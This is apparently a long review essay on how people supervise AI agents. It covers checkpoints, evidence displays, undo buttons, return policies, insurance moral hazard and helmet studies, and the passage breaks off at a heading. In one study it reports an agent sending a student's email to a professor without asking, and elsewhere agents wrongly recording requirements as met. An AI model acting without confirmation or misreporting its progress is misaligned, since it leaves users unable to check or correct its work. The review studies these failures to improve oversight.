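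The second study tested three kinds of summary, and participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Every participant judged some answers with this display and others with the ordinary record of steps. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% without it, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 12. The reported averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

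When people found an error, they were faster with the new display, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271. But the display also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because of its green check marks, which appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Confidence matters for delegation because people who are sure they would catch an error have less reason to withhold tasks from an agent. It may be most misplaced for the worst errors, since the 73 experienced users surveyed for *Babysitting AI Agents* rated more severe failures as harder to notice.

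### When to interrupt, and what people miss while watching

An agent could ask its user to check its work at a few well-chosen points, rather than at every action, which may be too often, or only at the end, which may be too late. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses those points by weighing the time a person spends confirming against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test, 48 people each supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, sometimes with the model's checkpoints and sometimes with a single check at the end.

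Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from early mistakes, where checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. They added 4.5% when the agent went wrong late. But the model assumes that a person who checks always recognizes whether the work is correct, and the other experiments show that people often don't. The participants also had reason to stay alert, since six of their seven trials contained an error. If frequent prompts reduce attention over weeks of use, each extra checkpoint has a drawback that the model leaves out.

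Participants in both conditions also had a kind of undo, because they could mark the agent's first wrong step and have it redo everything from there. Zhou and colleagues were studying when to ask, so they gave everyone this option. Removing it for half the participants would have tested how undo affects checking. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undo works on real files and databases, but not how having it changes people's behavior.

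*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared supervising an agent with doing the task oneself. Dark patterns are interface designs that push users into choices against their interests, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent, Operator, doing eight others. They could pause the recording or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

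When people supervised the agent, avoidance rates rose for ten of the sixteen dark patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. For harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. The improvement came partly from the agent, which made the choices that people were approving and which the researchers had picked because it resisted dark patterns best. Participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognizing it, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected.

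These participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked them to confirm something, such as placing an order, whereas the coding testers approved most dangerous commands. People may have kept reading Operator's requests because they appeared only at consequential moments, but having a researcher with them during the hour-long session may also have made them more careful.

In interviews with Tang and colleagues, participants were happy to let an agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make hard-to-reverse financial decisions themselves. Students studied by Pochampally and colleagues regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. These preferences suggest that undo could persuade people to hand over tasks they now do themselves. But the researchers chose the tasks in both studies,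 so they didn't observe what people would delegate if they could undo the agent's actions.

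## Does being able to undo a decision make people commit more readily?

Shoppers are more likely to place an order when they can reverse it, and in one set of studies they also spent less time deciding. But people who can still change their minds are often less satisfied with their choice than people who can't. Experiments need to measure these effects separately, and the same goes for delegation and vigilance with an AI agent. A user with an undo button might hand over more tasks, read the agent's plan less carefully, or judge the finished work differently.

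### Why a reversible choice can be worth more

Economists use the term option value for what a person gains by being able to decide later, when she knows more. Suppose the office worker is thinking of letting her agent reorganize the shared folder under a new filing scheme. There is an even chance that the scheme suits her colleagues and saves them $300 worth of time. Otherwise it confuses them and costs $400. If she could never go back, she should expect to lose $50:

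0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $400 = −$50

She should therefore keep the old folders. Now suppose she can try the scheme for a week and restore the old folders if it fails, so that a failure costs only $40:

0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $40 = $130

Being able to reverse the gamble makes it worth taking. The option is worth $130 to her, not the full $180 difference, because without it she would have declined the gamble and lost nothing.

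The calculation assumes that she finds out in time when the scheme has failed. If she finds out with probability q, the gamble is worth −$50 + $180q, so it pays off on average only if q is at least 28%. The probability is well above that for a bad filing scheme, because colleagues who can't find their files will complain within a day, but it may be lower for a deleted contract, because months can go by before anyone looks for it.

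People don't always judge the value of keeping options open well. In *Keeping doors open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004), players tended to keep options available even when doing so reduced their earnings. Dan Ariely's website describes the computer game they played, in which students clicked on doors to enter rooms that paid money. When doors shrank and eventually vanished if left unvisited, students wasted so many clicks on saving them that their earnings fell by 15%. They kept doing this even when each switch also cost them a cash fee. The tendency persisted despite practice and information about the payoffs, and the last experiment gave initial evidence that players were motivated by loss aversion rather than a desire for flexibility.

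In the game, players did best by picking one room and staying there. Outside the game, payoffs change, so keeping a second option available is often sensible. The result still suggests that users could value an undo button more than its practical benefit justifies, but it doesn't show that having one would make them delegate more.

### Buying things that can be returned

A store's return policy lets customers undo a purchase. As Wood (2001) explains in *Remote purchase environments*, people who buy from a catalog or a website first decide whether to order and then, after delivery, whether to keep the product. Ordering is risky because they can't learn much of what they need to know until the product arrives. A lenient return policy reduces that risk.

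Wood first studied this in her doctoral dissertation, described in the University of Florida's *UF Study* (1998). She asked 120 marketing students to predict what they would do in various shopping scenarios. Under a lenient return policy, they were more likely to order, took less time to decide, and tended to think of the order as a trial. Further experiments, in which people ordered real products from a catalog, supported these results.

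The shorter decision time is the closest measure of care here, but like a drop in checking time, it is ambiguous. Shoppers may decide faster because they are careless, or because studying a shirt's photograph for another five minutes would tell them little that they won't learn when it arrives. To test whether lenient return policies make people careless, a researcher could plant a flaw in the product description and compare how many shoppers notice it under each policy.

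Wood found that people who ordered under a lenient return policy were less likely to send the product back, contrary to retailers' worry that such policies bring more returns. These customers expected higher quality when they ordered and perceived higher quality when the product arrived, so a thin shirt seemed light rather than flimsy. Wood attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see the evidence one expects. She also thought that while people waited for delivery, they forgot they had ordered only on trial and came to feel they already owned the product. Similarly, a user might hand a job to an agent as an experiment, think of it as done by the time the agent finishes, and never decide whether to keep the result.

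*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. Overall, lenient return policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. The effect depended on which part of the policy was lenient, and most parts have a rough counterpart in an undo button.

| Lenient part of the policy | Effect on shoppers | Counterpart in undo |
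|---|---|---|
| Money: more of the price refunded | More purchases | More of the loss restored |
| Effort: fewer steps to return | More purchases | Fewer steps to undo |
| Scope: more products covered | More returns | More kinds of action covered |
| Time: a longer return period | Fewer returns | A longer period for undoing |
| Exchange: cash instead of store credit | Fewer returns | No close counterpart |

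If the pattern carried over, a one-click undo that restores everything would encourage delegation most. A longer undo period would give users more time to notice hidden errors, but it might also lead them to put off reviewing the agent's work, which would leave errors in place for longer. Shoppers given more time to return products return fewer of them, perhaps because they put off the return or grow attached to the product.

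Reversibility can also affect how much people commit to at once. *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets* describes an experiment in which participants imagined buying a condominium and chose its optional features. Those who could change their selection without penalty chose more features and spent more in total than those who could not. Participants whose choice was final expected to regret something they had done more than something they had left undone, while those who could change it expected the opposite. An undo option might therefore make users more willing to delegate if fear of regret is holding them back. But the experiment covered only one imagined purchase, so participants did not bear the consequences of their choices.

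### Satisfaction after a reversible choice

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to develop photographs and had each student print two pictures from their time at the university. Each student then kept one print and gave up the other. Some, chosen at random, had about five days to change their minds and swap the prints, while the others could not swap. Gilbert and Ebert followed the feelings of 25 students. Over the next few days, those who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could (r = 0.45, a fairly large correlation). The gap remained after the chance to swap had expired, but by then it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only one student had asked to swap, and the analysis excluded her.

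These students knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those facing a final choice may have chosen more carefully. To rule that out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which students learned about reversibility only after they had chosen. Sixty students ranked nine art posters, and each could take home the one they had ranked third or fourth. After they picked, the experimenter told some that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month and told the rest that the choice was final. Half of the students predicted how they would feel, and the other half ranked the posters again fifteen minutes later. The 14 who couldn't exchange their poster moved it up by an average of 0.7 places. The 15 who could exchange it showed no such increase.

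The students didn't foresee this effect in either experiment. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to another 89 students, 66% said they would prefer the version that allowed an exchange.

The groups were small, and the key result of the poster experiment only just reached significance. More than a third of the sixty students chose the poster they had ranked lower, so many of them can't have cared much which one they got. But later work is consistent with that result. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports two experiments at the University of Amsterdam. In one, while people could still change a decision, ideas connected with it came to mind more easily than neutral ideas. In the other, making a reversible decision reduced people's working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) and increased their regret. The analysis suggested that people felt more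 regret because they went on thinking about the options, which took up working memory.

A review from the same university, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, calls the evidence for lower satisfaction and higher regret unequivocal, but adds that researchers have only recently begun to study the causes. The idea that people keep thinking about the options doesn't fit all the data. Gilbert and Ebert's two groups of photography students reported thinking about their prints almost equally, though people may not be able to report such thoughts accurately.

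Wood's shoppers thought more highly of products that they could return, which seems to contradict these results. One likely reason is that shoppers take a generous return policy as a sign that the store trusts its products, while an experimenter's offer to swap two prints is no evidence of either print's quality. Users could see an undo button as a sign that the company trusts its agent or as an admission that the agent makes mistakes.

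The research on satisfaction also suggests that undo may make people more critical of an agent's work. Gilbert and Ebert compare a committed car owner, who learns to love a cramped roadster, with a buyer who can still return it and so keeps noticing how small it is. *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014) proposes that reversible decisions strengthen people's concern with preventing losses more than their interest in gains. If users of agents reacted this way, undo would make them more vigilant after the action, the opposite of risk compensation. But dwelling on a choice also takes up working memory that users need for finding errors. Reconsidering a preference, such as which poster to keep, is also a different task from searching for a hidden mistake.

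### Students and an email that an agent could not take back

In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, students rated an AI agent after each of five tasks. The researchers chose the participants from 64 students who had answered a screening survey, in which only 6% said they preferred to delegate fully.

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email to a professor than for any of the other tasks, which had average ratings between 2.40 and 2.85 out of 5. The lowest average was for the task with the highest stakes, checking which file to submit as a final assignment. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

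The comparison with the assignment is weak evidence that irreversibility matters more than stakes, because the agent only identified the file. Students could check its answer before taking the irreversible step of submitting the assignment themselves. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 versus at least 4.30 for every other task, so poorer work may explain some of the lost trust. Practice and novelty could also have contributed, since every student did the tasks in the same order.

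Irreversibility had much less effect on the students' wish to check the agent's work. Their ratings of how much supervision a task required and how much they wanted to verify the result did not differ significantly between tasks. The email averaged highest on both, so a larger study might find a difference. The ratings suggest that students wanted to confirm an irreversible action beforehand more than they wanted to inspect the result afterwards.

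Pochampally and colleagues leave two experiments to future work. One would vary reversibility and visibility independently while keeping the stakes constant. The other would compare different levels of built-in confirmation prompts in a between-subjects design, which could show whether the prompts change trust.

### How far a return policy resembles undo

Shoppers inspect what they buy without special effort. Someone who orders a shirt tries it on and sees that the sleeves are too short. But when an agent has renamed two thousand files, its user has to search for the one that is missing. So q is close to 1 for the shirt and could be close to 0 for the contract in the filing example. Evidence that people order more readily when they can return things gives some reason to expect people to delegate more when they can undo an agent's work, but the low rate of returns is no reason to expect that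 users will catch and reverse an agent's errors.

People may not undo a decision even when they notice a problem with it. *Having second thoughts* (2013) observes that people often don't revise a reversible choice, and Gilbert and Ebert suspect that stores offer returns because most dissatisfied customers never return what they bought. A company that judges an automated agent by how often users press undo could therefore overestimate how well the agent works.

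Undo also changes when checking is useful. If a deleted contract can't be recovered, the office worker has to catch the mistake before the agent acts. With undo, she can find the mistake in the log an hour later and reverse it. A user who stops reading prompts but reviews the finished folder may be protecting herself well, so an experimenter who measures only the time spent checking before an action would misjudge her.

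A generous return policy works partly like insurance because it shifts some of the shopper's loss to the store. When a shopper sends back a shirt she has worn once, she recovers her money, but the store may not be able to sell the shirt. Undo restores the folder without leaving anyone else with a loss.

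## Do insured people take less care in laboratory experiments?

In some laboratory experiments, insured people take less care, mainly when losses are likely and they would pay little of the loss themselves. When losses are rare, the drop in care is smaller and harder to detect. These experiments are useful for thinking about AI agents because a policyholder with a $50 deductible (the part of a loss she pays herself) and a user whose agent has a $50 cap can each lose at most $50 from a mistake. But the insurer has to pay the rest of the policyholder's loss, whereas the cap prevents any loss beyond $50.

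### Three effects of insurance that are easy to confuse

Ex ante moral hazard means taking less care to prevent a loss because someone else will bear part of it. A cyclist with theft insurance might buy a cheaper lock. Ex post moral hazard means using more services once insured, such as a patient seeing her doctor more often because the visits are free. Adverse selection means that riskier people buy more cover. If cyclists who park at the railway station are the keenest to insure, insured bicycles will be stolen more often even if nobody changes locks. Selection can also work the other way, because cautious people may buy both the insurance and a better lock.

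Healthcare Economist's *On moral hazard and insurance* (2006) notes that the economist Steven Shavell excluded selection from his theoretical work by assuming that everyone is identical. Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning insurance at random.

Insurance usually discourages prevention when the insurer can't observe it, but a premium that reflects prevention restores the incentive. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyzes insurers who can observe a customer's care separately from those who can't. Suppose a $20 lock cuts the yearly chance of losing a $500 bicycle from 10% to 4%. The lock saves an uninsured cyclist $30 a year on average, so she buys it. If she has full cover from an insurer who can't see the lock, it saves her nothing. With a $100 deductible it saves her $6 on average, which is still less than the lock's price. But if the insurer can see the lock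 and charges a fair premium (one equal to the expected payout), the lock cuts her premium from $50 to $20, so she buys it. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker made the same point in their 1972 model.

### A flood in the laboratory

In the usual experiment, people have something to lose, know the chance of losing it, and can pay for protection. *Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) used a flood game with 357 participants, mostly students, in Amsterdam. Participants earned money in a clicking task, spent most of it on a virtual house, and kept 75,000 units as savings. The computer showed them the chance of a flood in each round and the damage it would do, up to 50,000 units.

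Each scenario lasted twelve rounds. In every round, a participant could pay for measures that reduced the damage from any later flood. She then paid her insurance premium and saw which of 100 houses had flooded. If hers was among them, she paid the deductible, which was 5%, 15% or 20% of the damage, from her savings. The measures lasted for the rest of the scenario and she couldn't sell them back, so they were worth most if she bought them in the first round.

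The software randomly assigned 59 participants to have no insurance and 121 to have compulsory insurance with a fair premium that did not depend on their protective measures. Three more groups of about 60 people each had the same insurance with a premium discount for protection, a loan to pay for protection, or both. The loan made no clear difference. The table shows average first-round spending on protection in the groups without a loan.

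| Insurance | 15% chance of flood | 3% chance of flood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,288 | 2,712 |
| 20% deductible | 5,421 | 2,727 |
| 15% deductible | 4,050 | 2,405 |
| 5% deductible | 3,471 | 1,793 |
| 20% deductible and discount | 9,233 | 3,850 |
| 15% deductible and discount | 8,417 | 3,283 |
| 5% deductible and discount | 8,967 | 3,550 |

When floods were likely, participants with ordinary insurance showed ex ante moral hazard. They spent between 26% and 52% less than uninsured participants, and they spent least when the deductible was smallest. When floods were rare, only the 5% deductible was associated with lower spending, and the evidence for this was weak in the first round but stronger over all twelve rounds.

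Mol and colleagues conclude that moral hazard is less of a problem when losses are improbable. They may be right, but their experiment could easily have missed a sizable effect. With a 3% chance of flood and a 15% deductible, insured participants spent about 300 units less than uninsured ones. But spending varied widely within the groups. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with insurance reducing spending by as much as 1,600 units, more than half of what the uninsured spent, or increasing it by as much as 1,000.

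When floods were rare, uninsured participants also spent surprisingly little on protection, which limited how much insurance could reduce spending. Without protection, they could expect to lose 18,000 units over the twelve rounds, compared with 900 for participants with a 5% deductible. Despite this twentyfold difference, the uninsured spent only about 50% more.

### Insured people who took more care

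With the premium discount, insured participants spent more on protection than uninsured participants, although the two groups had about the same incentive in expected value. Suppose protection reduces flood damage by 10,000 units and the chance of a flood is 15%. An uninsured participant saves 1,500 units per round on average. With a 15% deductible, an insured participant saves an average of 225 through smaller payments after floods. If the discount passes on the insurer's full savings, her premium also falls by 1,275, for the same total of 1,500.

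The discount probably worked better because it was certain. Insured participants with the discount received most of their benefit every round, while uninsured participants benefited only if a flood came. Participants in the discount groups also rated the protective measures as more effective afterwards and said they would feel less regret over an unneeded investment. The study tested the discount groups only against ordinary insurance, so it is less certain that insurance with a discount beats no insurance than that the discount works.

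It is less clear why insurance would increase care without a discount. Corcos, Pannequin and Montmarquette (2023) tested that possibility in an experiment, reported in *What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?* In their theory, people who dislike risk treat compulsory cover and measures that reduce losses as substitutes, so they should spend less on those measures once they have cover.

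Users of AI agents rarely get anything like a premium discount for being careful. Someone who reads an agent's log carefully gets no reward on days when the agent makes no mistakes. A company that wants its employees to keep checking could reward them, perhaps by giving larger budgets to those who catch deliberately planted errors.

### When prevention mostly helps other people

Insurance also creates a problem among policyholders, who share the cost of each other's losses through their premiums. Suppose ten people share a pool and one of them spends $10 on prevention that reduces the pool's expected claims by $30. Everyone's premium falls by $3, so the person who paid is $7 worse off. If all ten do the same, each spends $10 and saves $30 in premiums. Economists call it free riding when people leave such spending to others.

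In many laboratory games about shared benefits, people contribute more than self-interest would suggest. Berger and Hershey (1994), in *Moral Hazard, Risk Seeking, and Free Riding*, suspected that this cooperation depended on losses being certain. They ran insurance experiments that differed only in whether losses were certain or random, with 101 participants according to Mol and colleagues. People cooperated much less when losses were random. Berger and Hershey attribute this to both free riding and risk seeking, where risk seeking means that people would rather gamble on avoiding a loss than pay a definite cost to reduce it.

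An agent's errors also cause random losses. If a team shares an agent's budget, any member who checks its purchases protects everyone's money, but she may well find nothing wrong. If Berger and Hershey's result applies here, goodwill toward colleagues would motivate people less than it does when they can see exactly what their contribution will achieve.

Sharing a loss can also affect which risks people choose. In *Shared losses reduce sensitivity to risk*, participants chose between certain and risky rewards. They were less sensitive to risk when they believed another party would share any loss than when they would bear it alone. In the flood game, everyone got the same house and decided only how well to protect it. The flood game is therefore more relevant to vigilance, while choosing between certain and risky rewards is closer to deciding which tasks to delegate.

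### Health insurance in Mexico

A randomized rollout in Mexico provides a test with real insurance. Seguro Popular, a public program that began in 2004, offered health cover to people outside the social security system. Researchers led by Gary King divided areas around clinics into matched pairs and randomly chose one area in each pair to get a local campaign and a stand where families could enroll. In *Moral Hazard and Selection Among the Poor*, Spenkuch (2011) analyzed the 50 pairs with survey data, which had 32,426 respondents at the start. After ten months, the share of people with insurance had risen by about 28 percentage points more in the areas with the campaign than in the others.

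Spenkuch measured care by whether people had received a flu shot, an eye exam, a pelvic exam, a Pap smear or a mammogram in the past year. In the randomized comparison, insurance reduced use of these services by an estimated 0.131 standard deviations among people who enrolled because the program had reached them. Simply comparing insured with uninsured people would have suggested that insurance makes people more careful, because before the campaign insured people used these services more, by 0.145 standard deviations on average.

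The estimate is fragile, however. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and none of the five services shows a significant fall on its own. King and his colleagues analyzed nearly the same figures service by service and reported no change. Spenkuch argues that averaging the five gives a more powerful test, which is reasonable since all five estimates are negative. But the effect is smaller and is not statistically significant when the analysis compares each person's behavior before and after. Reported smoking, drinking and seat belt use did not change, although Spenkuch doubts that people answered those questions accurately.

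Insurance also made the preventive services cheaper, which should have increased their use, so Spenkuch thinks the true loss of care was larger than the estimate. The same problem arises if software that adds undo also makes the user's log easier to read. Checking could then stay constant because undo reduces it while the clearer log increases it. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of undo should keep the log the same in both groups.

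The Mexican results are a reason to be cautious about surveys that find no moral hazard. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral hazard in natural disaster insurance markets*, found none in survey data from Germany and the United States, and suggest that strong risk aversion or features of the market could explain this. But the surveys did not assign insurance at random. If careful people are more likely both to buy insurance and to prepare for disasters, a drop in care caused by insurance may not show up in the data. Data on AI agents have the same problem, since users who turn on a spending cap may check their agents more than other users do because they were already cautious.

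### Why people keep taking care

A deductible leaves people with something to lose, and participants in the flood game responded to its size. But the money they stood to lose can't fully explain their spending. With a 5% deductible and a 3% chance of flood, they spent an average of 1,793 units on protection, though even complete protection would have saved them only 900 units in expected payments. Dislike of risk is a weak explanation for the extra spending, because a flood would have cost these participants at most 2,500 units out of savings of 75,000.

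Worry may better explain why some participants invested more in protection. Those who worried more about flooding invested more, as did those who thought that protection worked. The researchers asked about these attitudes after the game, so having invested may have influenced the answers. Participants also bought extra protection after their own house flooded, but not after a neighbor's did. If users of AI agents behave similarly, they may check an agent's work for weeks after it deletes something it shouldn't have, but change little after hearing that this happened to a colleague.

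People may also misjudge the chance of a loss. Everyone in the flood game knew the exact probability, but a known 3% chance can still feel larger. When the chance of flood rose fivefold, from 3% to 15%, uninsured participants' spending rose only 2.7 times. This could still be sensible, since the best amount of checking in the office-worker model also rises more slowly than the risk. Spending twice the expected loss is harder to justify. Inexperience may explain some of that spending, because participants invested less in later scenarios. A half-hour experiment on agents could therefore overstate how much people will check after months of use.

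Norms may also encourage people to take care. A policyholder who leaves her door unlocked costs other people money, and the cooperation that Berger and Hershey started from suggests that some people take that into account. A cap removes this motive because nobody else pays when a capped agent makes a mistake. People might therefore check the agent's work less under a cap than under insurance with an equal deductible, even though they have the same amount at stake.

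### A $50 cap and a $50 deductible

Suppose the office worker lets her agent buy supplies with her own money. As in the earlier example, the agent makes a serious error in 5% of jobs, an uncorrected error costs $1,000, and her time is worth $1 per minute.

Now she sets a cap so that the agent can lose at most $50 per job. In the formula for the best checking time, $50 replaces the $1,000 loss. She checks for only 27 seconds and catches 20% of errors. Insurance with a $50 deductible would lead her to the same choice, because she would again pay $50 for each missed error. The consequences are very different:

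| Protection | Checking time | Errors caught | Loss she bears | Loss the insurer bears | Total cost, including her time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 min | 96% | $2 | $0 | $8.44 |
| Insurance, $50 deductible | 27 s | 20% | $2 | $38 | $40.45 |
| $50 cap | 27 s | 20% | $2 | $0 | $2.45 |

The insurer would have to charge $38 per job to break even, so the worker would be better off without insurance unless she strongly dislikes risk. If the insurer could see how long she checked and set the premium accordingly, she would go back to checking for 6.4 minutes and her premium would fall to $1.90. The cap doesn't require this monitoring, because the other $950 never leaves her account and her brief checking is therefore the right amount for everyone.

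This holds only if the cap limits all the harm. An agent that orders the wrong $40 part stays under the limit, but the part may ruin a machine worth thousands. If the machine belongs to her employer, she is again like an insured person, because someone else bears the loss. The limit also applies to each job separately. If she delegates twenty jobs instead of one because of the cap, she expects to lose $40 in total and could lose $1,000. Unlike insurance, a cap also prevents the agent from making a good purchase for $60.

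Participants in the flood game paid a percentage of the damage, so reducing the damage also reduced their payment. This deductible is closer to an undo button that restores a fixed share of any loss than to a cap. Under a $50 cap, the worker loses $50 whether the error would otherwise have cost $60 or $6,000, so she has no reason to take more care to avoid the larger error.

Protection in the flood game reduced the damage from floods but not their likelihood. Economists call this self-insurance, and they call reducing the chance of a loss self-protection. Mol and colleagues note that in Ehrlich and Becker's model, insurance replaces self-insurance but can accompany self-protection, and they warn against generalizing from one to the other. Checking an agent's work is mostly self-protection, because it makes an uncorrected error less likely. Participants also bought flood barriers only once,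 at the start of a scenario, which is more like choosing an agent's permissions before a job than monitoring the agent while it works.

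## Does wearing a bicycle helmet make people take more risks?

In Gamble and Walker's experiment, people wearing a helmet took more risks in a computer game, but no larger study seems to have confirmed this. Field experiments have not shown that giving cyclists a helmet makes them ride faster. Unlike the insurance in the flood game, a helmet can't protect a player's winnings. If wearing one still makes players take more risks, a reassuring badge on an AI agent could make its users less careful even if the badge doesn't change what they can lose.

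### A balloon game played in a helmet

Gamble and Walker told 80 adults that they were studying eye movements during computer tests of risk taking. They randomly assigned 39 people to wear a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear a baseball cap, the eye tracker's two standard mounts. They did not track anyone's eyes, but the experimenter adjusted the headgear and ran a fake calibration to make the story believable. Participants therefore had no particular reason to think of the helmet as protection.

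Participants then played the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Each press of a button inflates a balloon and adds a little money to the player's winnings for that balloon. The player can bank the money at any time but loses it if the balloon bursts first. Each of the 30 balloons burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. A player's score is the average number of presses on balloons that did not burst. The money was fictional, and participants were not paid for taking part.

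Helmet wearers averaged 40.4 presses and cap wearers 31.1 (d = 0.59). Helmet wearers also scored higher on a 40-item questionnaire about sensation seeking, the taste for thrills and new experiences (means of 23.2 and 18.8, d = 0.73). Anxiety did not differ between the groups, so the helmet does not seem to have worked by calming people. Gamble and Walker suggest that it acted as a prime, a cue that influences behavior without the person noticing, and that it made people bolder in general by bringing safety to mind.

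Taking more risk in this game raises average earnings, up to 64 presses per balloon. A player who always stops after 31 presses keeps her money on 76% of balloons and earns an average of 23.5 units per balloon, counting one unit per press. If she stops after 40, she keeps it on 69% and earns 27.5. Stopping after 64 earns 32. Both groups were therefore too cautious on average, and the helmet wearers were closer to the best strategy. Similarly, an office worker who delegates more after seeing a safety badge could be correcting excessive caution.

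### Other explanations for the result

The experimenters knew the purpose of the study and could see who was wearing the helmet. Radun and Lajunen (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, argue that the experimenters may have unintentionally conveyed their expectations to participants while fitting the headgear. Such expectancy effects have averaged as much as d = 1 in some types of experiment, which is larger than the helmet effect. Radun and Lajunen acknowledge that nobody can tell whether this happened. The experimenters could have avoided the problem by having someone who did not know the hypothesis fit the headgear.

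Gamble and Walker also did not report how they recruited participants. Radun and Lajunen suspect the participants were unpaid students, some of whom may have heard of the laboratory's widely publicized helmet research. A student who guessed the hypothesis might have taken more risks to help the researchers.

The sensation-seeking result is odd because the questionnaire is supposed to measure a stable personality trait, which a few minutes in a helmet should not change. More thrill-seekers may have ended up in the helmet group by chance. Sensation seekers also tend to press more in the balloon game, so this imbalance could have produced both results. Participants filled in the questionnaire only after putting on the headgear, so there is no earlier score to check. But chance alone would produce such a large difference in only about one in 500 experiments. Gamble and Walker do not appear to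 have published a reply to these criticisms.

### A second experiment with a different gamble

Schmidt and colleagues used the same cover story with 40 people in Germany, half of them in helmets, but replaced the balloon game with 240 rounds of choosing between two gambles with even odds. One gamble always paid either 11 cents or nothing. The other ranged from very safe (5 or 6 cents) to nearly as risky as the first (1 or 10 cents). Participants knew the odds and kept their winnings.

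The helmet did not increase risk taking in general. People without helmets chose the riskiest gamble in 26% of rounds when the alternative was the safest one, and more often as the alternative became riskier. Helmet wearers chose it about half the time regardless of the alternative (49% against the safest). They did not report feeling safer, and both groups averaged about 22 on sensation seeking, close to Gamble and Walker's helmet group. This is weak evidence that Gamble and Walker's cap group scored unusually low, although the two samples came from different countries.

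The researchers also used EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, to measure theta waves (four to eight cycles per second) over the front of the head. These waves tend to grow stronger when people make errors or face conflicting options, so researchers use them as a sign of cognitive control, the ability to keep one's behavior in line with one's goals. Theta waves were weaker in the helmet group (d = 0.7), which Schmidt and colleagues interpret as reduced control. But the strength of participants' theta waves was not significantly related to how often they chose the riskiest gamble. Also, only the helmet group wore a shower cap and helmet over the electrodes, and the added weight or discomfort could have affected the readings.

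This experiment neither confirms nor refutes the original result. Schmidt and colleagues predicted a general rise in risk taking but found a different pattern. The comparison between 49% and 26% was one of five they could have made, and its statistical significance would be borderline after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The games also differ in ways that could matter. Players of the balloon game don't know the odds, and performance on one risk game does not always correlate with performance on another. For example, *Pro Free Will Priming Enhances “Risk-Taking” Behavior in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that priming affected choices in a card game but not in the balloon game.

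Paying participants real money was an improvement, but it gave them little reason to choose carefully. Every gamble was worth 5.5 cents on average, so participants could expect about €13.20 whatever they chose, and they actually won an average of €13.16. The balloon game can also be played for real money, and players can then earn less by stopping too early or too late. In *The moderating role of legal emotions*, for example, players earned 0.01 yuan per press.

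### Why the groups were too small

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. To have 80% power in a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual threshold for significance, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed. The table shows the number needed for the effect that Gamble and Walker reported and for two smaller effects.

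| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Power with 40 per group | Power with 20 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 45 | 74% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 26% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 392 | 14% | 9% |

Schmidt and colleagues had 20 people per group, so they would probably have missed a general rise in risk taking even if it were as large as the one in the original study. Their failure to find a rise is therefore weak evidence against such a rise.

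In the original experiment, Gamble and Walker planned for an effect of 0.63 standard deviations because they hoped the helmet would have a substantial effect. Radun and Lajunen question why they expected such a large effect when participants might not even recognize the helmet as safety equipment. With 40 people per group, only a difference of about 0.45 or more counts as significant. If the true effect were 0.2, any significant result in the predicted direction would be more than twice the true size. By a rough calculation, Gamble and Walker's data are compatible with effects from about 0.14 to 1.04. A direct replication with several hundred people per group could narrow this range, but nobody seems to have published one.

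Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) made a similar claim about religion. They reported nine studies in which reminders of God made people take more risks, supposedly because they expected divine protection. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two preregistered replications with a total of 1,104 participants, neither of which reproduced the effect. The combined data from these replications and the two original studies were about 11 times more likely if reminders had no effect than if they had one. *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists another failed replication by Boyce and colleagues (2023).

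A reminder of God is very different from a helmet, but both are cues of protection that are supposed to make people bolder about unrelated risks. All nine of the original religious studies had significant results, but the effect failed to replicate. That is a reason to be cautious about the single significant result for helmets.

### Helmets on a real hill

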